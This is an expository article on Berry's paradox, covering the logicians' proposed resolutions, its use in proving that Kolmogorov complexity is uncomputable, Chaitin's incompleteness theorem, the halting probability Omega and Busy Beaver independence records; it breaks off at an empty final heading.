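# Berry's paradox and Kolmogorov complexity

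## What is Berry's paradox, and how have logicians tried to resolve it?

Berry's paradox is a contradiction in the ordinary idea of naming numbers. It arises from the English phrase "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables". The phrase seems to name one integer, which by its description takes at least nineteen syllables to name, yet the phrase has only eighteen. The paradox is named after G. G. Berry of the Bodleian Library in Oxford. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made it known by publishing it while he was looking for a contradiction-free foundation for mathematics. Logicians class it with the semantic paradoxes, which involve the relation between words and what they stand for. The best-known of these is the liar, "This sentence is not true".

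Nobody has found a resolution that all logicians accept. Mathematicians have meanwhile adapted the reasoning by replacing the English word "nameable" with an exact notion, which turns the contradiction into a proof that something is impossible.

### The argument and the syllables

"Integer" here means a whole number from zero up, because there would be no least one if negative numbers were included. A name of a number is an expression that picks out exactly that number. For example, "twelve" and "the sum of five and seven" are both names of 12.

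1. English has a finite stock of syllables, so only finitely many expressions have fewer than nineteen of them.
2. Each name picks out one integer, so only finitely many integers have a name that short.
3. There are infinitely many integers, so some of them have no name that short.
4. Any collection of integers with at least one member has a least member. So there is a least integer with no name of fewer than nineteen syllables. Call it B.
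5. The phrase "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables" picks out B and nothing else, so it is a name of B.
6. The phrase has eighteen syllables. So B does have a name of fewer than nineteen syllables, which contradicts step 4.

The phrase in step 6 has 18 syllables: the (1), least (1), integer (3), not (1), nameable (3), in (1), fewer (2), than (1), nineteen (2), syllables (3). The paradox also works with other measures of length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) uses a limit of 100 symbols and a phrase that has 93, including spaces.

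Whitehead and Russell (1910), in *The Theory of Logical Types*, a chapter of their *Principia Mathematica*, remark that the phrase in fact denotes 111,777. That figure comes from counting the syllables of numerals read aloud, a search Landon Elkind reconstructed in the bulletin of the Bertrand Russell Society (2025). Below a thousand, the longest numeral is 777, "seven hundred and seventy-seven", with ten syllables. The word "thousand" adds two, so a number under a million reaches nineteen only if the part before "thousand" has at least seven. No number under a hundred has more than five, so 77,777 has only seventeen. "One hundred and" has four syllables, and the smallest number that adds the other three is eleven. The smallest number with nineteen syllables therefore starts with 111 and ends with 777, the only ending with ten syllables. Its total is 7 + 2 + 10 = 19, and every smaller number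 has eighteen syllables or fewer.

Americans often leave out the "and". Without it, 111,777 has seventeen syllables and 777 has nine, so the part before "thousand" needs eight. "One hundred" provides three of them, and only "seventy-seven" provides the other five. Elkind therefore thinks 177,777 is the number that fits the description.

Neither reading of "nameable" produces a paradox. If only numerals count as names, step 5 fails because the phrase is not a numeral. It is consistent for 111,777 to have an eighteen-syllable description but no numeral under nineteen syllables. To get a contradiction, descriptions have to count as names too. But then 111,777 is the wrong answer, since it equals 111 × 1,007, and "one hundred and eleven times one thousand and seven" has fourteen syllables. Whitehead and Russell's paragraph thus uses "nameable" in a narrow sense to find the number and in a wide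 sense to derive the contradiction.

Arithmetical descriptions alone would not produce the contradiction either. If names may contain "times", "plus" and "squared" but not "nameable", the phrase is again not a name in the relevant sense, and it denotes some integer without contradiction. The paradox arises only if names can include phrases that are themselves about naming.

### Berry, Russell and the first printings

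Berry was one of the few people who corresponded with Russell about mathematical logic before *Principia*, and only Berry's letters survive. BRACERS (2003), the catalogue of the Bertrand Russell Archives, lists a letter of 19 September 1905, which is reproduced in volume 5 of Russell's *Collected Papers*. That December, Russell read *On Some Difficulties in the Theory of Transfinite Numbers and Order Types* in London. In a footnote, he thanks Berry for a proof about ordinals, but the paper does not include the syllable paradox. Ordinals are numbers that mark places in an ordered series, and they continue past all the finite places to a first infinite one, then the next, and so on.

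The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in *The Unknowable* (1999), relates that the historian Alejandro Garciadiego tracked down Berry's letter and found a different paradox in it, about the first ordinal that no finite number of words can name. There must be such an ordinal, because there are more ordinals than finite strings of words, yet "the first ordinal that no finite number of words can name" names it in a finite string of words. If the report is right, the syllables and the finite integers came later, from Russell or from some other exchange between the two men. *Principia* says only that Berry "suggested" the contradiction, which is consistent with this. Oddly, Whitehead and Russell list the ordinal version as a separate paradox and cite the Hungarian mathematician Julius König and two others for it, but not Berry. The integer version is an improvement because it needs no theory of infinite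 numbers.

The paradox's first printing is usually dated to September 1906, in Russell's *Les paradoxes de la logique* (1906), a reply to the mathematician Henri Poincaré that Russell wrote in English and Louis Couturat translated. The familiar English wording, with the credit to Berry, appears in Russell's "Mathematical Logic as Based on the Theory of Types" of 1908, and according to Elkind the wording in *Principia* is identical. In a later letter, from November 1906, Berry discussed the liar paradox using his former maid, Elsie Coombes, as the example, according to BRACERS (2014). Russell described Berry as "the only person in Oxford who understood mathematical logic" in a note dated to around 1960 by BRACERS (2003). In another late note Russell restated the paradox, incorrectly according to BRACERS (2006).

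Jules Richard, a lycée teacher in Dijon, had published a closely related paradox in 1905. He imagined a list of all the real numbers that can be defined in finitely many French words, then defined a number that differs from the *n*th number on the list in its *n*th decimal place. This definition also uses finitely many French words, so the number must be on the list, but it can't be, because it differs from every number there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic*, Richard thought the definition was circular because it refers to a collection that would include the number being defined.

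### Russell's orders of names

Poincaré took up this diagnosis, and Russell generalized it into the vicious-circle principle: "Whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection." The Berry phrase violates this principle because it refers to all names and would itself be a name.

*Principia* sorts names into orders to avoid the paradox. Elementary names are proper names, which label a thing without describing it. First-order names describe a thing without referring to any totality of names. A second-order name may refer to all the first-order names, a third-order name to all the second-order ones, and so on. The word "nameable" has no meaning unless an order is specified, and any name that contains "nameable by names of order *n*" is of an order higher than *n*.

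When Berry's phrase specifies an order of names, it becomes "the least integer not nameable by first-order names in fewer than nineteen syllables", which is a second-order name. The integer it picks out has no first-order name of fewer than nineteen syllables, so even a short second-order name for it creates no contradiction. The added words push the phrase past eighteen syllables, but the extra length is not why the contradiction disappears. If "ninety" replaces "nineteen", the phrase is far below its own limit, but it is still a second-order name and still creates no contradiction.

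The vicious-circle principle therefore blocks Berry's phrase, but it also rules out many phrases that never caused any trouble. For example, "the least integer that has a name" refers to all names of integers and is itself one of them, yet it plainly picks out zero. Under the principle, it is meaningless until someone assigns it an order.

The orders also got in the way of ordinary mathematics, which constantly generalizes about all the properties of a thing without first sorting them by order. To recover that mathematics, Whitehead and Russell assumed the axiom of reducibility, which states that for every property there is another, of the simplest kind available for things of that type, that is true of exactly the same things. This does not bring the paradox back by supplying Berry's integer with a low-order description, because the axiom guarantees only that a property exists, not that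 English can express it in under nineteen syllables. Still, Whitehead and Russell admitted that the axiom could hardly be called self-evident, and they defended it mainly by its consequences.

### Tarski's levels of language

In the Polish logician Alfred Tarski's scheme of 1935, a language L₀ does not contain the word "true" as applied to its own sentences. That word belongs to a second language, L₁, which is used to talk about L₀. Truth for L₁ belongs to L₂, and so on. Naming must be divided in the same way because it is defined in terms of truth. The description "the *x* such that A(*x*)" names a number *n* when A is true of *n* and of nothing else. "Nameable in L₀" is therefore an expression of L₁. The Berry phrase, written with "nameable in L₀", is a short L₁ name for an integer that has no short L₀ name, so there is no contradiction.

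Tarski also proved a theorem showing that the separation is necessary. Any theory that contains ordinary arithmetic, together with the equivalence between each of its sentences and the statement that the sentence is true, is inconsistent. The proof uses the liar paradox, but Berry's reasoning gives a parallel result for naming. Suppose L₀ is a formal language with enough arithmetic to refer to its own expressions through code numbers, and suppose it had a formula that correctly expressed "*e* names *n*" for all its own expressions *e*. Then L₀ could also express "*n* is the least number that no expression of fewer than *k* symbols names". Written out in full, that might take five thousand symbols plus the digits of *k*. Let *k* be a million, which has seven digits. Then an expression of about five thousand symbols names a number that no expression of fewer than a million symbols names. This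 is impossible, so Berry's reasoning proves that L₀ cannot define its own naming relation.

English speakers, however, attach no level to the words "true" and "name". The American philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated this in "Outline of a Theory of Truth" (1975) with an example repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and Jones says that most of what Nixon says about Watergate is false. Under Tarski's rules, each remark would have to be on a higher level than the other, so the two could not both be made. Yet people make such remarks all the time, and the remarks produce a contradiction only in unlucky circumstances.

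The hierarchy also has trouble with general claims about its levels. A defender believes that on every level some integer has no name of fewer than nineteen syllables, but this claim is about all the levels, so it cannot be stated on any of them. The same is true of the phrase "the least integer not nameable on any level in fewer than nineteen syllables", which sounds as meaningful as the original. If it does have a meaning, the paradox returns. Whitehead and Russell gave a partial answer by treating a claim about all orders as shorthand for many separate claims, one for each order. This lets the defender assert a generalization but not deny one, because denying it means saying that it fails on some level or other, which is again a claim about all the levels.

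Kripke's alternative keeps a single language, in which the word "true" at first applies to nothing. Sentences get a truth value in stages, once the sentences they depend on have theirs, and some never get one. One can treat naming in the same way. "Twelve" gets its reference at once. The Berry phrase can get one only after every short expression has turned out not to name some particular integer. Because the Berry phrase is itself one of those short expressions, it never gets a reference, so it names nothing and step 5 fails. However, someone looking at the construction from outside can see that the phrase names nothing, and can work out which integer is the least without a short name. Nobody can say this inside the language, because "nameable" stays undefined for that integer. The outside observer therefore needs a higher-level language, as in Tarski's approach.

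### Changing the logic

Kripke's construction allows statements that are neither true nor false, so it gives up the law of excluded middle, by which either a statement or its negation holds. Step 4 depends on this law, although none of the six steps mentions it. To see why, take any statement A and form the collection that contains 1, and also contains 0 if A holds. The collection is not empty, because it contains 1. If it has a least member, that member is either 0, in which case A holds, or 1, in which case A does not. So if every non-empty collection of integers has a least member, "A or not A" holds for every A. A logician who gives up excluded middle for statements about naming therefore cannot use step 4, and the argument stops before it reaches B. The drawback is that the least-member principle, which mathematicians use routinely, no longer applies to every property that English can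 express.

The philosopher Graham Priest instead accepts the conclusion. Priest is a leading advocate of dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, and the case for it rests partly on a pattern that Priest finds in most paradoxes of self-reference. To apply it to Berry's paradox, let *w* be the set of integers nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables. For any set *y* of such integers that has a brief enough description, consider the least integer not in *y*. This integer is outside *y* by definition, but it is in *w* because "the least integer not in" followed by the description of *y* is a short name for it. If *y* is *w* itself, the least integer not in *w* is both outside *w* and inside it. Priest argues that paradoxes of the same kind should have the same kind of solution, which here is that B both is and is not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables. This requires a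 logic in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

Several philosophers dispute whether Priest's pattern captures all and only the paradoxes of self-reference, which weakens the demand for a single solution. Dialetheism has the merit of accepting all six steps. But it is especially hard to accept here, because the expressions of fewer than nineteen syllables form a finite list, and a definite integer would have to both have and lack a name on it.

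### Rayo's number

Separate levels are useful because they make definitions of Berry's type legitimate. On 26 January 2007 the philosopher Agustín Rayo took part in a "Big Number Duel" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a contest to name the largest finite number. Rayo's entry was, in essence, the smallest number bigger than every finite number that an expression of at most a googol (10¹⁰⁰) symbols can name in the language of first-order set theory. That language has signs for membership, equality, "not", "and" and "there exists", and variables that range over sets. A formula names a number if that number is the only thing that satisfies it.

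The definition is far shorter than a googol symbols, so if it could be written in the language of first-order set theory, the number it names would have to be bigger than itself. But to say which formulas are satisfied by which sets, Rayo used a stronger, second-order language, which has variables for collections of sets as well as for sets. Tarski's argument shows that some stronger language was needed. Rayo's phrase therefore lies outside first-order set theory, just as "not nameable in L₀" lies outside L₀, and it defines a number without contradiction. Rayo conceded that no list of axioms that a program could write out fully determines the second-order language, so a person who doubts that its sentences have a definite meaning apart from the axioms may also doubt that the definition picks out one number.

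### Two exact substitutes for "name"

Rayo specified the language of names before using the word "name". Mathematicians who use Berry's reasoning do the same, choosing one of two languages.

In the first, a name is a program, which is a finite text in a fixed programming language that a computer with unlimited memory can carry out step by step. A program that halts names its output. The Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* and halts.

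In the second, a name is a formula of a formal theory. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of proof exact enough that a program can check any proof, and so can list all the theorems. The theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements about the natural numbers. A sound theory is consistent, since a statement and its negation are never both true, but a consistent theory may prove false statements. A formula with one free variable names *n* in the theory if the theory proves that *n* is the only number that satisfies the formula.

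Under either definition, whether an expression names 111,777 no longer depends on how someone interprets English. A program names the number if it outputs it and halts, and a formula names it if the theory proves that the formula is true of that number and no other.

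## Why can no program compute the length of the shortest description?

When programs serve as names, the counterpart of the Berry phrase is "the least number that no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs". Such a number exists for every *n*, and the phrase identifies it. If some program computed K, then for large *n* a program of *n* bits or fewer could find this number and output it. That would be a contradiction, so no program computes K.

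### Shortest programs

Programs here are strings of bits, and K(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. The output can be a string or a number, because we can list all bit strings by length (the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) and number them from zero, so that each string corresponds to a number. K(*x*) is finite because some program contains a copy of *x* and prints it. That program is longer than *x* by a constant number of bits.

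Researchers also use a variant in which no program may be the beginning of another, so that each program marks its own end. As Shen (2011) notes in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*, the two versions differ by an amount on the order of log *n* for strings of *n* bits, which one can usually ignore. (Logarithms here are to base 2, so log *n* is roughly the number of binary digits in *n*.)

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the definition independently. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) dates Solomonoff's work to 1964, Kolmogorov's to 1965 and Chaitin's to 1966. Solomonoff was interested in induction, Kolmogorov in information and Chaitin in randomness.

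Probability theory gives no way to rank one particular sequence of coin tosses as more random than another. A million zeros and the record of a million actual tosses are equally probable outcomes, but the shortest programs that print them differ greatly in length. The instruction *print "0" 1000000 times* has 23 characters, or 184 bits at eight bits each. If the actual tosses have no pattern, the shortest program that prints them is about as long as the record itself, which takes about a million bits.

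A string can also look patternless and still have a short program. Bédard's example is the first ten billion decimal digits of π. Their frequencies look random, so a code based on frequencies needs about 33 billion bits for them. But a short program can print them by adding up the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …). This series converges so slowly that no real computer would finish, but K depends on a program's length, not its running time.

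### Changing the programming language

K depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. The invariance theorem states that for any two languages A and B there is a number *c* such that the values of K in A and B differ by at most *c* bits for every *x*. The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A, which is an A program that runs any B program. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for *x* gives an A program for *x*, so K in A exceeds K in B by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with A and B exchanged.

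The proof assumes that the interpreter can take in the B program without lengthening it. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a language that breaks this assumption. Its only useful programs consist of an ordinary program written twice in a row. The language can still carry out every computation, but every complexity is twice what it is in an ordinary language, so the difference between the two grows without limit. The definition of K therefore allows only languages whose shortest descriptions are at most a constant longer than those in any other language.

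For a short string, the constant can matter more than the string, because any string has a one-bit program in some suitably designed language. Kolmogorov expected the complexities given by reasonable languages to differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands" (quoted in Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, 2004). A difference of that size would be negligible for the text of *War and Peace*, Kolmogorov's example, but not for a single word.

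### Most strings have no short program

There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 programs with fewer than *n* bits, and each outputs at most one string. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so at least one of those strings has no program shorter than itself, which makes it incompressible.

The same count shows that nearly all strings are close to incompressible. A program more than 10 bits shorter than an *n*-bit string has at most *n* − 11 bits, and there are only 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 such programs. Fewer than 1 in 1,024 *n*-bit strings can therefore have a program that short. The true share is even smaller, because some of these programs never halt, output strings of other lengths, or output the same string as another program.

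For a million fair coin tosses, the chance that a program shorter than 999,990 bits can produce the record is thus below 1 in 1,024. The chance of saving more than 100 bits is below 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. In this sense, a typical record of tosses has no pattern. According to Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, the logician Per Martin-Löf exactly defined statistical tests for randomness and proved that incompressible strings pass them all.

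A counting argument proves that incompressible strings exist but does not identify any of them. Computing a string's K would be enough to tell whether it is incompressible.

### The proof that no program computes K

Berry's reasoning rules out every method of computing K(*x*). *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026) instead explains the uncomputability of K by the failure of one method, which is to run every program in order of length until one outputs *x*. Some programs never halt, and the search would wait forever at the first of them. This explanation leaves open whether a different program could find K(*x*) without running any others.

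1. Suppose some program computes K. Given any *x*, it halts and outputs K(*x*).
2. Use it as a part of a larger program, which also contains a number *n*. The larger program computes K(0), K(1), K(2) and so on, and outputs the first *x* it finds with K(*x*) > *n*.
3. The search always succeeds. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so only finitely many numbers have K(*x*) ≤ *n*.
4. The length of the larger program is a constant, for the supposed program and the search loop, plus about log *n* bits for writing down *n*.
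5. When *n* is large enough, this total is less than *n*. The larger program then has fewer than *n* bits and outputs a number that no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs. This is impossible, so the program supposed in step 1 does not exist.

Suppose the program for K and the search loop together take 10,000 bits, and let *n* be 20,000. Writing *n* in binary takes 15 bits, so the whole program takes little more than 10,015 bits. (Bédard's way of writing *n*, which also marks where the number ends, would take 29 bits instead of 15.) Yet the program outputs a number whose shortest description takes more than 20,000 bits. A longer program for K would lead to the same contradiction. If it took a billion bits, *n* could be two billion, which has only 31 binary digits.

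Vitányi finds informal suggestions of the theorem in Solomonoff's 1964 papers and a plain statement of it, without proof, in Kolmogorov's 1965 paper. In 1970, Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin published what may have been the first written proof.

### What happened to the contradiction

The least *x* with K(*x*) > 20,000 exists and is precisely defined. There are fewer than 2²⁰⁰⁰¹ programs of 20,000 bits or fewer, so at least one of the first 2²⁰⁰⁰¹ numbers has no program that short. The least such number therefore has at most 6,021 decimal digits, which would fit on a few printed pages. A program can output it by printing those digits, but every program that outputs it has more than 20,000 bits.

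The phrase "the least *x* with K(*x*) > 20,000" is much shorter than that, but it is not a program. To turn it into one, a programmer would need a way to compute K. Bédard likewise says that the phrase specifies the number uniquely but is not an algorithmic description of it. The phrase can be written as a formula of arithmetic that is true of this number alone, because K can be defined in arithmetic even though no program computes it.

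In the English version, the corresponding step is the claim that the Berry phrase is itself a name, and logicians disagree about whether to reject that step or another one. This disagreement does not arise with programs, because the phrase would become a short program only if K were computable. The contradiction therefore refutes only the assumption that K is computable.

For any finite collection of strings, there is a program that contains a table of the correct values of K. But Vitányi's version of the theorem shows that if every value a program gives is correct, it gives values for only finitely many strings.

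Lower bounds are almost as hard to compute. Suppose a program outputs, for every *x*, a number no greater than K(*x*). Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff show that these outputs can't grow without limit. The proof uses the same search, but for the first *x* whose lower bound is greater than *n*. If the lower-bound program and the search loop take 10,000 bits, no output can be much above 10,000, even though nearly all long strings have a far higher complexity. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem extends this limit from computing lower bounds to proving them.

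### Approximating K from above

Upper bounds are much easier to compute, since the length of any program that outputs *x* is one. An algorithm can start with the length of a program that prints *x* and run all the shorter programs in parallel, one step of each at a time. Whenever one of them halts with output *x*, the algorithm lowers the bound to that program's length if it is less than the current bound. There are only finitely many shorter programs, so the bound reaches K(*x*) after a finite time and stays there.

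There is no general way to tell when the approximation has reached its final bound, because a shorter program that is still running might yet halt and output *x*. For a particular *x*, someone may manage to prove that all the remaining programs run forever. But Vitányi points out that a test that worked for every *x* would make K computable, since one could run the approximation until the test confirmed that the bound was final. For the same reason, no program can calculate from *x* how long to wait.

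In practice, people get upper bounds on K from file compressors. A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that outputs the original file, so K is at most their combined length. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) also lists probabilistic models and learning systems as possible sources of computable upper bounds.

How close such a bound comes to K depends on the data. For the digits of π, a compressor that uses only frequencies would overestimate K by tens of billions of bits. In his work on sorting data by compression, Vitányi therefore assumes that natural data contain no such hidden mathematical structure, only regularities that a good compressor finds. This is reasonable for many files, but nobody can check it by computing K.

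Vitányi is more critical of a popular method that estimates K for very short strings from how often small idealized computers output them. The formula the method relies on is correct only up to a constant, which Vitányi puts at far more than 100 bits. The complexities in the experiments are below about 20 bits, so the error could be much larger than the values being estimated.

Bruno Bauwens and colleagues proved that a program can compute, for any *x*, a list containing a program for *x* that is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest. The list's size grows only with the square of the length of *x*. But no program can pick out such an entry for every *x*, because subtracting the constant from the entry's length would give a lower bound on K that grows without limit, and no program computes such a bound.

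### The halting problem

The approximation could certify its result if it could detect programs that never halt. Deciding whether any given program halts is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it. Computing K is exactly as hard as solving the halting problem.

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008) describe in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* how a program could compute K if there were a halting test. It would go through all programs in order of length, skip the ones that never halt, and run each of the others to the end. The first one to output *x* has length K(*x*).

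They state the converse without proof, but one follows from Berry's reasoning. Suppose a program computes K, and we want to know whether a program *p* of at most 20,000 bits halts.

1. Compute K for every string of 40,000 bits. There are far too many for any real computer, but only finitely many.
2. Run the approximation from above on all these strings until every bound has come down to the true value. Let *t* be the number of steps for which each candidate program has then run.
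3. Run *p* for *t* steps. If it has not halted by then, it never will.

To see why step 3 is correct, suppose *p* halted only after more than *t* steps. Then *p* could serve as a timer. A new program could run *p* until it halts, count the steps, and run the approximation for that many steps. This is long enough for every bound to be correct, so the new program would know the complexity of each 40,000-bit string without using the program for K. It could then output the first incompressible one, which exists by the counting argument. If its instructions take 10,000 bits, the new program has at most 20,000 more for *p* and 16 for the number 40,000, so little more than 30,016 in all. But an incompressible string of 40,000 bits has no program that short. (If the instructions took more than 10,000 bits, the same argument would work with longer strings.)

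Berry's reasoning therefore also gives a proof of Turing's theorem. A halting test would make K computable, and no program computes K.

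## What does Chaitin's theorem say that a formal theory cannot prove?

Chaitin's incompleteness theorem states that for every consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic, there is a number L such that the theory cannot prove "K(*x*) > L" for any particular *x*. The inequality is true for all but finitely many *x*, because only finitely many programs have L bits or fewer. The theory can still prove every true upper bound "K(*x*) ≤ *n*", because some program of at most *n* bits outputs *x*, and the theory can prove this by reproducing the program's run step by step.

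Chaitin published the theorem in papers from 1971 and 1974. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff point out that in the first he measured complexity by the number of states of a Turing machine, rather than in bits. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and has a separate set of instructions for each of its states. The theorem applies even to theories that contain very little arithmetic. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states it for every consistent formal theory that contains Robinson's arithmetic, which has seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication, and no principle of induction.

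### The proof

No program computes K, but a program can search for proofs about K, because checking a proof is mechanical. In his 1993 lecture *The Berry Paradox*, Chaitin therefore changes Berry's phrase to refer to the first number that the theory proves has no short program.

1. Write a program that goes through all finite texts in order of length and checks whether each one is a proof of "K(*x*) > N" for some particular *x*. At the first such proof, it outputs that *x* and halts.
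2. The program takes *c* bits for the proof checker and the search loop, plus about log N bits for writing down N.
3. Choose N large enough that this total is no more than N.
4. Suppose the theory proves "K(*x*) > N" for some *x*. Then the search ends, and a program of at most N bits outputs the *x* it found. So K(*x*) ≤ N, and the theory has proved a falsehood.
5. The search took finitely many steps, so the theory can verify them and prove "K(*x*) ≤ N" too, which makes it inconsistent.

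A consistent theory therefore cannot prove "K(*x*) > N" for any *x*, so N can serve as L. Step 4 alone is enough for a sound theory. Step 5 extends the result to theories that are consistent but prove some false statements about other matters.

The *x* in step 4 is the one whose proof comes first in the search. It need not be the least number with K(*x*) > N, because a larger number might have a shorter proof. In a consistent theory the search never finds a proof, so the program runs forever without outputting a number, whereas the phrase "the least *x* with K(*x*) > 20,000" does refer to a definite number.

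### A worked example

Suppose the proof checker and search loop take 10,000 bits. The number 10,014 has 14 binary digits, so with N = 10,014 the whole program has 10,014 bits. That is just short enough for the proof to work, so L can be 10,014.

Suppose we toss a coin 20,000 times and write down the result as a string of bits. By the counting argument, the chance that the string's complexity is 10,014 or less is below 1 in 2⁹⁹⁸⁵. Yet the theory cannot prove "K(*x*) > 10,014" for this string or any other.

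The theory can prove that some 20,000-bit strings have complexity above 10,014, because counting programs is ordinary arithmetic. This amounts to proving a very long statement, "the first 20,000-bit string has complexity above 10,014, or the second one has, or the third …", but the theory proves none of its parts. This gives the first incompleteness theorem. Since the theory proves none of the parts, it could settle them all only by refuting them all, which would contradict the long statement. So for at least one 20,000-bit string, a consistent theory neither proves nor refutes "K(*x*) > 10,014".

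It also follows that the theory can prove only finitely many strings incompressible. Landsman (2026) notes this in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* for theories like ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The theory in the example cannot prove any string longer than 10,014 bits incompressible.

A program can calculate a suitable L from a description of the theory, but *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* proves that no program can output, for every consistent theory of this kind, a specific *x* for which "K(*x*) > L" is true and unprovable. Suppose such a program existed. Start with a sound theory, add the true statement that the program supplies as a new axiom, and repeat with the enlarged theory. Each new theory has a higher L, because it proves a lower bound that the previous one could not. Now add all the new axioms to the original theory. They are all true and a program can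 list them, so Chaitin's theorem applies to the combined theory and gives it a finite L. But this theory proves arbitrarily high lower bounds, a contradiction. Gödel's proof, by contrast, does supply a specific unprovable sentence for each theory.

### Coin tosses as a source of axioms

Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, consider adding a randomly chosen axiom to Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers, including induction. They toss a coin *n* times and add the axiom "K(*x*) ≥ *n* − 1,000", where *x* is the resulting string. The axiom is false with probability below 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and if *n* is large enough, Peano arithmetic could not have proved it. No program that takes *n* as input can replace the coin by producing a string that satisfies the inequality for every *n*.

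The stronger theory is of little use. Suppose that, for some statement A chosen in advance, the new axiom leads to a proof of A for more than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the *n*-bit strings. Peano arithmetic proves by counting that the axiom is true for at least one of these strings, and A follows whichever one it is. So Peano arithmetic already proves A without any coin tosses. The random axioms are unprovable, but if Peano arithmetic cannot already prove a statement chosen in advance, the chance that adding a random axiom makes it provable is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

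Random axioms can still make proofs shorter. The argument just given combines a separate proof for each of an enormous number of strings, so the ordinary proof of A may be exponentially longer than the one from a random axiom. Bienvenu and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this kind of growth unless NP and PSPACE, two standard classes of computational problems, are equal.

### Shortest programs and Omega

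In his lecture, Chaitin extends the theorem in two ways. The first concerns what he calls elegant programs, those for which no shorter program produces the same output. Proving that an N-bit program is elegant takes about N bits of axioms. Suppose a program searches for the first proof that some program of more than N bits is elegant, then runs that program and outputs its result. If N is large, the search program is shorter than the program it found and has the same output, so the program it found is not elegant, which contradicts the proof. In the worked example, the theory cannot prove that any program much longer than 10,014 bits is elegant.

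The second extension is about the halting probability, Ω, which is defined for a programming language in which each program marks its own end. A computer reads bits from coin tosses until they form a complete program, and Ω is the probability that this produces a program that halts. A halting program of *n* bits contributes 2⁻ⁿ to Ω, so a three-bit one would contribute 1/8. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, objects that Ω is not strictly the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, but the objection does not affect what follows.

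The first N binary digits of Ω contain enough information to decide which programs of up to N bits halt. To decide this, one can run all programs in parallel, add each program's contribution to a running total when it halts, and stop when the total reaches the number given by the N digits. If a program of up to N bits halted after that, it would add at least 2⁻ᴺ and push the total above Ω, so any such program still running will never halt. Someone who knows the N digits can therefore list every output of programs of up to N bits and choose a string that is not on the list. That string has complexity above N, so no program much shorter than N bits can output the digits. A theory with a short proof checker therefore cannot prove what the digits are, because a program much shorter than N bits could then find them by searching the theory's proofs.

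So determining N digits of Ω takes about N bits of axioms. This also holds for digits scattered through the expansion, though Chaitin's first proof of that did not use Berry's reasoning, but a later one did.

Chaitin concludes that the digits of Ω are "true for no reason", since the only way to prove them is essentially to assume them. In a mailing-list message titled *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, Raatikainen replies that many simple theorems also follow only from axioms more complex than themselves, and that it would be absurd to call those theorems true for no reason. His objection to the phrase seems right, but it does not affect the theorem about Ω.

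### Numbers for real theories

*From Philosophy to Program Size* defines the complexity of a theory as the length of the shortest program that lists all its theorems. In 1994 Chaitin worked out the constants for a version of LISP. *The Limits of Mathematics* reports that a theory of complexity N cannot prove that any specific object has complexity above N + 2,359 bits, and cannot determine more than N + 7,581 digits of Ω. To get a figure for ZFC, one still needs the length of a program that lists its theorems.

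In a related competition, people try to build the smallest Turing machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, which gives an idea of how short such a program can be. The current machines search through all proofs from the axioms and halt if they find a proof of 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, such a machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove this because, by the second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove its own consistency.

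BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson started in May 2016 with a 7,910-state machine. It used a different statement, whose unprovability rests on an unpublished proof by Harvey Friedman. Stefan O'Rear had reduced the number of states to 748 by the end of that month. The number then fell slowly, to 432 in August 2025, when Andrew Wade held the record. Four new records followed within eleven days in October 2026, at 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. The discoverers of the 254- and 230-state machines used ChatGPT, and AI models helped write computer-checkable proofs for the last three machines. Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine dates from 21 October.

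All these machines use two symbols and start on a blank tape. Any machine whose halting ZFC cannot decide has at least six states, because a computer-checked proof has established the longest that a five-state machine can run before halting. Aaronson conjectured that twenty states are enough for a machine whose halting ZFC cannot decide, and that ten are enough for Peano arithmetic.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of L, though none of them is a value of L. A machine with 215 states and two symbols has 430 instructions. Each instruction either halts the machine or specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state comes next. That gives 861 possibilities, so each instruction takes just under 10 bits and the whole machine takes about 4,200. A search for proofs of "K(*x*) > N" would also need the definition of K and some way to output *x*. Even so, L for ZFC is probably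 in the thousands of bits in a reasonable language, which is less than the complexity of a typical record of about ten thousand coin tosses.

### Does L measure the strength of a theory?

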